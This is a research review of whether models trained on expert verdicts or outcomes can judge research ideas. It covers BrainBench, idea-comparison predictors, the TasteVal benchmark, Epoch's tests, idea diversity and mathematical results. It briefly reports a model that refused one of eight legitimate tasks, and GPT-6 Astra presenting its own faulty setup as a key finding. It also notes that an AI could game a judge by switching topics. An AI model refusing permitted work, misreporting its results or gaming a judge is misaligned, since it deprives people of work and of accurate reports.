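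Researchers have already begun to use models trained on expert verdicts as judges. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) uses two models, fine-tuned by the method of Gong and colleagues, to compare AI-written and human economics ideas. An idea scores well if it resembles those that top economics journals publish. If the scores depend partly on topic, an AI system could raise its score by switching to subjects that these journals favour, without producing better ideas.

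Gong and colleagues propose a more cautious use, in which a model handles the submissions it is most confident about and people review the rest. The models' confidence was related to their accuracy. The three small models were right 73% to 80% of the time on the quarter of management pitches where each was most confident, whereas the editors' confidence had no reliable relation to their accuracy. But the researchers say that such models will need regular retraining on recent decisions. Once journals used the models, some of those decisions would be the models' own, and a retrained model could get better at predicting verdicts each year without getting better at judging research.

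## Models tested against how the research turned out

An experiment can succeed even if every reviewer disliked the idea behind it. Research outcomes are a stronger test than expert verdicts because they can reveal errors that the model shares with the experts. In the simple model of TASTE above, a perfect judge matched only 68% of the researchers' choices, partly because the researchers shared a prejudice. If the test had scored everyone on which proposal was really better, the perfect judge would have scored 100% and each researcher 68%.

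Unlike expert judgments, outcomes exist only for research that someone carried out, and they show whether an idea worked but not whether the question was worth the effort.

### Picking the real finding in neuroscience

Luo and colleagues presented an early test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). It uses two versions of abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, with the same background and methods but different results. One version reports the real finding and the other an altered one. Neuroscientists chose the version they believed was real.

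The researchers took the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, without having the model answer a question. Perplexity is 1 divided by the (geometric) average probability that the model gives each successive piece of text, so text that is more predictable to the model has lower perplexity. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), a follow-up study, illustrates this with a perplexity of 1.459 for the real version and 2.173 for the altered one, which correspond to average probabilities of about 69% and 46%.

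The models outperformed the neuroscientists, and BrainGPT, a model that Luo and colleagues trained further on neuroscience papers, did better still. But the task may be much easier than research judgment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that even a small fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters scores over 80% on it. The correct result is one of the options, and a model may be able to spot the altered one because it fits the rest of the abstract less well.

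The follow-up study trained models on text in reverse order, and they also excelled at BrainBench. Success on this test evidently doesn't require reading the way a neuroscientist does. The result leaves open whether the models learned patterns in the brain or in the way neuroscientists write abstracts.

BrainBench also counts the published finding as the correct answer. If neuroscientists mostly publish results that fit the prevailing theory, a model that has learned the theory will score well even on findings that later fail to replicate.

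### Which of two ideas works better

Wen and colleagues gave models a task closer to the decisions a research lab makes. The model reads a goal and two ideas for reaching it, then predicts which idea will work better. The ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (getting it to ignore its safety rules), in which case the better idea is the one that succeeds more often.

The team extracted ideas and results from AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair came from the same paper's experiments, which makes the comparison fairer. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. A search agent also gave the model summaries of earlier papers.

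| Model | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 77.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored only 48% after being trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The researchers suspect that the model's own reasoning was too poor to learn from, since the model had started near chance.

The scores before fine-tuning may understate the models' predictive ability. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%, not 50%. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning could therefore come from more consistent answers.

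For a human baseline, the team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Five of them judged each of 45 difficult pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on a pair.

| Judge | Pairs correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 22 of 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 27 of 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 of 45 | 64.4% |

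The system beat the majority by seven pairs, which could be chance (p is about 0.13 if their errors are unrelated). The figure for the best experts is not good evidence of skill either, because the researchers picked the best expert on each topic using the same pairs they scored them on. If five people guessed nine pairs by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average.

The experts also agreed with one another less than it appears. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people answering by coin toss would each match their majority 69% of the time.

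A model that imitated these experts would have had very little to learn from them, because they did no better than chance. They may even have shared an error, since Wen and colleagues found that people were often misled by mathematically complex ideas that did not work. If so, a model would have scored higher on a benchmark of expert preferences by favoring complex ideas too.

### Whether the system used shortcuts

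Researchers usually publish a new method because it beat the old ones, so a model could do well by always picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous lab to the losing idea also didn't make the system more likely to pick it.

They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, and tested the 289 that were neither too rare nor too common. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% of the time when it pointed to the wrong one. The system seems to rely somewhat on these shortcuts, but 68.5% is too high for any one of them to explain most of its success.

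The most realistic test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, and the system predicted 21 of 33 outcomes correctly (63.6%). Guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models in a similar way, using outcomes from public benchmark leaderboards.

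### Planning a series of experiments

Choosing between two ideas takes one prediction, but a researcher can also run an experiment, learn from it and change course. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure how well models do this. Each of its eight tasks sets a problem in AI development, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test describes which experiments to run, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so that programming ability doesn't affect the comparison.

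A run ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total. The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and used the same coding model, with at least two experts on each task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they were paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline.

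The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours to reach the same score

If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 across tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, so the average does not mean it beat the experts on every task. It also refused to do one of the eight tasks. The next model that Jaffe and Sherburn report, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 1.68, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may not have beaten the experts.

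The baseline is the best result from about three people per task, and a larger group would probably have raised it. But the researchers averaged the model's six runs on each task instead of taking the best one. A run also cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

Models have improved more in speed than in quality. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. A separate measure, which compares final results regardless of compute, has doubled about every 15 months.

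### What the models' experiments looked like

The best solutions combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, from tuning a standard recipe to inventing a new component. It found no new components in these or in the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% changed a method's structure. TasteVal shows that a model can beat experts at this kind of work, although neither side did anything very original.

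The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its scores varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

In a side experiment, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs, using each experiment's description and earlier results from the same run. The researchers divided the errors by the typical change between consecutive scores. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and the researchers estimated that chance variation would leave even a perfect forecaster with an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors. No people made these predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models forecast better than experts.

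In the main test, models could also check their progress against a validation score, which measures a solution on data similar to the final test's. Researchers often have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts never tried the tasks without the score. But if the drop is real, much of the models' advantage depends on quick and reliable feedback.

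### Work without a score to check against

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, which offers much less feedback of that kind. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

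*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average. GPT-6 Astra also showed poor judgment about results in that round. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. According to Hong and colleagues, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

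Epoch's staff set the standard in these tests, so the scores reflect their judgment rather than research outcomes. But some of the failures, such as mistaking a faulty setup for a discovery, are errors by any standard.

Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The task is harder than a TasteVal task because it requires a new method. But the agents were compared with a single human success, and many researchers who tried to invent a training method would also fall far short of it.

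### Where the ability came from

The models in these tests learned from different kinds of information, so one that beats experts may not have learned to do so by imitating them.

| System | Main sources of its ability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGPT | General text and published neuroscience | Outperformed neuroscientists at recognizing real findings |
| Wen and colleagues' system | General training, then the outcomes of 6,000 comparisons between ideas | 64.4%, against 48.9% for the experts' majority |
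| Claude Opus 5.5 in TasteVal | Text, human ratings, trial and reward, and results during the run | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |

None of these models learned only from expert judgments. BrainGPT comes closest, because it learned to predict what scientists wrote. But a scientist who reports that a drug had no effect is recording a laboratory result, which they may not have expected. A model that learns from many such reports can learn about the brain without improving on anyone's judgment.

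Wen and colleagues trained their system directly on which ideas had worked. Its success therefore shows what training on outcomes can do. We can learn little from it about imitation, except that a model trained to imitate their experts would probably have been much worse.

The cause is hardest to identify for Opus 5.5. Current frontier models learn from human text, people's ratings, and trial and reward, and their developers don't publish separate results for each. In TasteVal, the model can also learn from the result of each experiment before designing the next. More time to think may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though the margin of error includes no gain. It often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. The model received no additional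 training, so any gain came from how it used what it already knew.

GPT-4, released in 2023, was also trained on an enormous amount of human writing, yet its multiplier was only 0.03. This suggests that training on what researchers wrote is not enough. But newer models also differ from GPT-4 in size and in the quality of their training text, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reward.

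### The missing experiment

To find out whether imitation can improve research judgment, researchers would have to train a model only on expert verdicts and then test it on outcomes. Wiggins and Kohen's study of graduate students had this design, with later grades as the outcome. For research ideas, it could work as follows:

1. Several experts independently judge a large set of paired ideas, without seeing the authors' names or discussing their answers.
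2. A language model learns to predict those judgments. Its earlier training data must end before any of the test outcomes became public.
3. Other researchers carry out the test ideas, including a random sample of those the experts disliked.
4. The researchers score the model on the outcomes, along with each expert, the experts' pooled judgment and an untrained copy of the same model.
5. They also train another copy on the outcomes of separate ideas, to see how much there was to learn.

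The researchers should use one set of pairs to choose the best expert and another to score that expert, so that lucky guesses don't inflate the standard. The comparisons would then help separate the possible causes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model beats a typical expert but only ties with the pooled judgment | It removed noise, which averaging can do without a model |
| The model beats the pooled judgment and the best expert, and the untrained copy does not | It combined the experts' knowledge, or their verdicts drew out knowledge it already had |
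| The untrained copy does just as well | The ability came from earlier training |
| Only the copy trained on outcomes does well | The experts share errors, or their verdicts contain too little information |

The second result would still be ambiguous, because a pretrained model has already read about many research outcomes. Training another copy on randomly shuffled verdicts would show how much of the gain came from learning the format of the task.

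The labor required is a major obstacle. Detecting a difference between 55% and 65% accuracy would take roughly 370 pairs of ideas if the two judges' errors are unrelated. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out all 740 ideas would take about 76,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work. Using each idea in several pairs or having AI agents run the experiments, as they do in TasteVal, would reduce the human labor.

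Of the studies described here, the one by Wen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model trained on expert judgments can exceed the experts. The main change would be to train the model on experts' guesses about the 6,000 pairs instead of the actual outcomes. At nine minutes a guess, collecting one for every pair would take about 900 hours. The outcomes of the 1,585 test pairs are already known, but experts would also have to judge several hundred of those pairs for comparison with the model. This test would leave out unpublished ideas, so it could not show how the model treats ideas that the field rejects.

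It would also need experts who can predict the outcomes better than chance, which the 25 researchers did not do on the 45 difficult pairs. A pilot could look for topics where experts do better. Replications might be a good place to start, since prediction markets have sometimes forecast their results well.

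## What choosing the most likely answer does to unusual ideas

A model that always gives the most probable answer avoids most blunders, because few experts make the same one. It also misses brilliant ideas when too few experts share them to make them the most probable answer.

Move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo shows how strong this effect can be. AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although its model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in ten thousand. Suppose that model gave its most likely move a probability of 50%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would then produce the most likely move 5,000 times as often as move 37. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would square that ratio, to 25 million.

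AlphaGo found move 37 because it used its model of human play only to suggest candidates. It then searched through possible continuations and evaluated the resulting positions, partly with a network trained on AlphaGo's games against itself to predict which positions lead to wins. A model of human play has no information about which positions lead to wins, so it can't distinguish move 37 from an equally rare beginner's mistake.

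### One enthusiastic reviewer

Averaging has a similar effect on judgments. Suppose ten reviewers all give one proposal a 6 out of 10. Nine of them give a second proposal a 4, and the tenth gives it a 10.

| Rule | Ten 6s | Nine 4s and a 10 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 6 | 4.6 | First |
| Most common score | 6 | 4 | First |
| Highest score (one champion decides) | 6 | 10 | Second |
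| Mean value, if each extra point doubles a project's value | 64 | 117 | Second |

The last row applies when a few successes account for most of the value. A score of 4 is then worth 2⁴ = 16, a 6 is worth 64 and a 10 is worth 1,024. If each reviewer is equally likely to be right, the second proposal is worth (9 × 16 + 1,024)/10 ≈ 117 on average.

A model trained on the individual scores could learn that the second proposal has a 90% chance of getting a 4 and a 10% chance of getting a 10. Its predictions would then still reflect the champion's opinion, and a funder could rank proposals by their chance of a 10. With this model, the opinion is lost only if the funder uses just the most probable score. If a model is trained on the panel's mean instead, its training data doesn't show that anyone gave the proposal a 10.

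One champion should decide only if champions are right often enough. With the values above, a lone 10 has to be right about 5% of the time for the second proposal to be the better choice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals deserve a 10, and each has one reviewer who recognizes this. The other 990 deserve a 4, but each reviewer mistakenly gives 2% of them a 10. With ten reviewers, about 181 of the 990 will have a champion by mistake, so champions are right 10 times out of 191, or 5.2%, which is just enough. If reviewers make this mistake 3% of the time, champions are right only 3.7% of the time and the safe proposals are better.

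Research ideas probably often get high scores by chance. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si et al., 2024), 79 researchers reviewed ideas for natural language processing projects. Overall scores for the 49 ideas written by people ranged from 1 to 9, with a standard deviation of 1.9. These ideas' average scores varied no more than they would have if the scores had been assigned to ideas at random. Reviewers agreed slightly more about ideas written by a language model.

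Removing noise can help a champion rule if it is done before the scores are combined. A separate model of each reviewer would remove that reviewer's occasion noise but keep the differences between reviewers. If this cut accidental 10s from 2% to 1%, champions in the example would be right almost 10% of the time.

### Chess puzzles with surprising solutions

A model that proposes ideas instead of judging them may produce proposals that are too conventional or too similar. Researchers can measure this with chess puzzles, because an engine can check whether a solution is correct and surprising. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, trained a network to imitate 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess. They had it generate a million positions and checked each one with Stockfish. They counted a position as having one clear solution if the best move was far better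 than the second best, and as counter-intuitive mainly if Stockfish had to search deeply before settling on the solution.

| Source of positions | One clear solution | Counter-intuitive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 4.32% | 0.71% | 0.03% |
| Lichess puzzles (the training data) | 95.25% | 2.25% | 2.14% |
| Network that imitates the puzzles | 23.44% | 0.93% | 0.22% |

The imitator produced puzzles that passed both checks only a tenth as often as they appeared in its training data. The share of counter-intuitive positions fell by more than half, and the share with one clear solution fell by three quarters, perhaps because a single misplaced piece can ruin a puzzle. The researchers drew a million varied samples rather than taking the single most probable position, so these losses come from imperfect imitation and not from low temperature.

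Feng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the network for every position that passed both checks. At first, the network kept generating one high-scoring puzzle. They fixed this by rewarding only positions that differed enough from earlier ones, and the share that passed both checks rose to 2.5%, slightly above that of the training data. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes similar repetition in another type of network. Making that network generate positions with different solutions reduced the repetition.

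Rewarding quality can therefore narrow a model's output more than imitation does. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also found that more accurate language models did not reliably give a wider variety of correct answers.

### Language models that repeat themselves

Si and colleagues had a language model generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the share of new ideas kept falling as the model generated more. Yet reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than those of human researchers (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10). An idea can look original on its own even if the model has produced twenty versions of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that scoring ideas one at a time can't detect this repetition, and that ideas rated as highly novel did not hold up when researchers carried them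 out.

A larger comparison gave similar results. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same research areas. They were also closer to the literature the agents started from than later human work was. Some of that closeness may come from the setup, since human authors have years to move away from the papers that inspired them.

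Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked language models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

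These figures overstate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers expressing different ideas still score above 0.8, because they answer the same question. The share of pairs scoring above 0.8 in the original study was only two to three times as high. The figures also lack a human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a model that imitated them faithfully might use it just as often.

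### How training can act like a low temperature

Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so low temperature can't explain the repetition they found. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes such repetition to the training after imitation, when models learn to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, they favored the answer to which a language model assigned a higher probability.

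Suppose the rating of answer y is its true quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α ln p(y), where p(y) is its probability before this training. The standard training method also penalizes the model for moving away from p, with a strength of β. The best the model can do is then to give answers with probabilities proportional to

p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Equally good answers have the same second factor, and the first factor has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/(1 + α/β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and an idea that was nine times as common as an equally good one becomes 81 times as common.

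Imitation alone does not have to narrow a model in this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained to imitate could produce output that was either less or more varied than their training data, and that further training could correct both problems.

Raising the temperature afterwards may not restore the lost variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases one option was over a million times as probable as the alternative, and a temperature of 2 would still leave it about 1,100 times as probable.

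Changing the prompt works somewhat better. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* raised a measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the possible answers worked about as well. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

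### Whether science is narrowing

Evidence on science as a whole is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature*, examined 41.3 million papers and found that AI adoption shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%, as researchers moved towards areas with plenty of data. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI also received 4.85 times as many citations, which gave researchers a good reason to adopt it. But the study covers several eras of AI, including tools that only analyze data and don't propose ideas.

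Studies disagree about whether language models narrow scientific research. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that the diversity of topics stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, apparently because the field was already converging on deep learning, and fell faster in the health and life sciences after 2022. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) found that scientists who adopted the models cited more diverse, newer and less-cited work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) also reports more exploration after the models spread, but the heaviest users were more exploratory before then.

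The effect on unusual ideas probably depends on what the tool does. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, didn't choose research topics, but it made unusual projects easier by giving researchers information about proteins that few people had studied. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that basic research on proteins without a known structure then rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with one.

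### Most unusual ideas are bad

Losing unusual ideas is often worthwhile, because most of them fail. The 20 risky proposals in the earlier example were worth less on average than the conventional one, so dropping such ideas raises the average value of those that remain.

That helps anyone who has to act on each idea, as a chess player has to act on each move, but it hurts a laboratory that can test every idea cheaply and keep the best, because the laboratory never sees the rare success. Most research falls in between, since a failed project uses up time and money but rarely cancels out a successful one.

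### Sampling widely and then filtering

A laboratory can avoid much of this trade-off by having the model generate ideas at a high temperature and a consistent judge pick the best ones. AlphaGo similarly used search to evaluate the moves suggested by its model of human play.

Finding very rare good ideas requires a very accurate judge. If a good idea turns up once in 10,000 samples, 30,000 samples have a 95% chance of including it and will contain three copies on average. A judge that always recognizes it but also approves 1% of the bad ideas will pass about 300 bad ones. A second check reduces these to about three if the judge's mistakes are random, but leaves all 300 if the mistakes follow a pattern. The noise removal that makes a model's proposals conventional is therefore useful in the model that judges them.

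Si and colleagues tried this approach in 2024, with little success. Besides the shortage of distinct ideas, their best automatic judge agreed with the reviewers' verdicts only 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. The researchers warned that a more consistent automatic judge might be "trading variance for bias". When one of them reranked the ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 selected ideas matched the automatic judge's selection, and the hand-picked set scored higher on average (5.3 against 4.9). Language models have since become better at predicting experts' ratings.

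Filtering worked better for chess puzzles. Feng and colleagues sorted generated puzzles by their counter-intuitiveness scores, and experienced players chose a few from the top of each list. Eight strong players then rated ten of these puzzles at 2.48 out of 3 for creativity, compared with 2.39 for ten from chess books and 1.70 for ten from Lichess. With so few puzzles, the gap between the first two scores is too small to show that either set was more creative.

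### Constructions that experts did not expect

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that current AI systems can produce unusual ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers already used (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Another proof in the same release settled a question that Aaronson had helped to pose, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

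Other AI results have contradicted experts. For eight decades, most experts agreed with the mathematician Paul Erdős about the largest number of pairs of points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that an OpenAI model then found a better arrangement, which looked nothing like the square grids behind the old record. In a November 2026 post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, so a model that gave those colleagues' most common answer would have been wrong.

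These results show that training on human text does not confine a system to ideas that people find likely. They are weaker evidence about what imitation alone can do, because current models also learn through trial and reward. Mathematics also has an unusually good way to test ideas. The Unique Games proof comes with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step, so a strange construction can pass even if no mathematician likes it. And people had already chosen the problems, so the systems didn't have to judge which questions were worth asking.

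### Filters that penalize unusual ideas

Filtering fails when the judge has the same bias against unusual ideas as the experts. A judge trained on grant reviews would probably learn to score the most novel proposals lower, as reviewers do. One trained on ordinary preference ratings would learn the raters' preference for familiar text.

Existing language models have related weaknesses as judges. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that they tend to call research ideas moderately novel even when their own reasoning supports a different verdict. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes in the instructions greatly changed how accurately they judged novelty, especially when some of the ideas came from a language model. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per example and found that models' scores matched people's less well on answers that divided the raters, as a proposal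 with one champion and nine sceptics would.

Stricter filtering makes a shared prejudice more damaging. Suppose the quality of conventional and unusual ideas follows the same bell curve, and a judge makes no random errors but marks every unusual idea down by one standard deviation. If the judge accepts half of the conventional ideas, it accepts 16% of the unusual ones. If it accepts only one in 1,000 conventional ideas, it accepts about one in 46,000 unusual ones. Generating more ideas and keeping only the top-rated ones therefore reduces an unusual idea's chance of acceptance from about a third of a conventional idea's to about a fiftieth.

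The damage can accumulate if developers train new models on the ideas that a filter approved. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated this with simple statistical models and a filter that favored samples close to a biased reference. When the selected samples replaced the earlier data, a minority group of cases vanished at two of the three sample sizes tested and almost vanished at the third. Keeping the earlier data slowed the loss but did not stop it.
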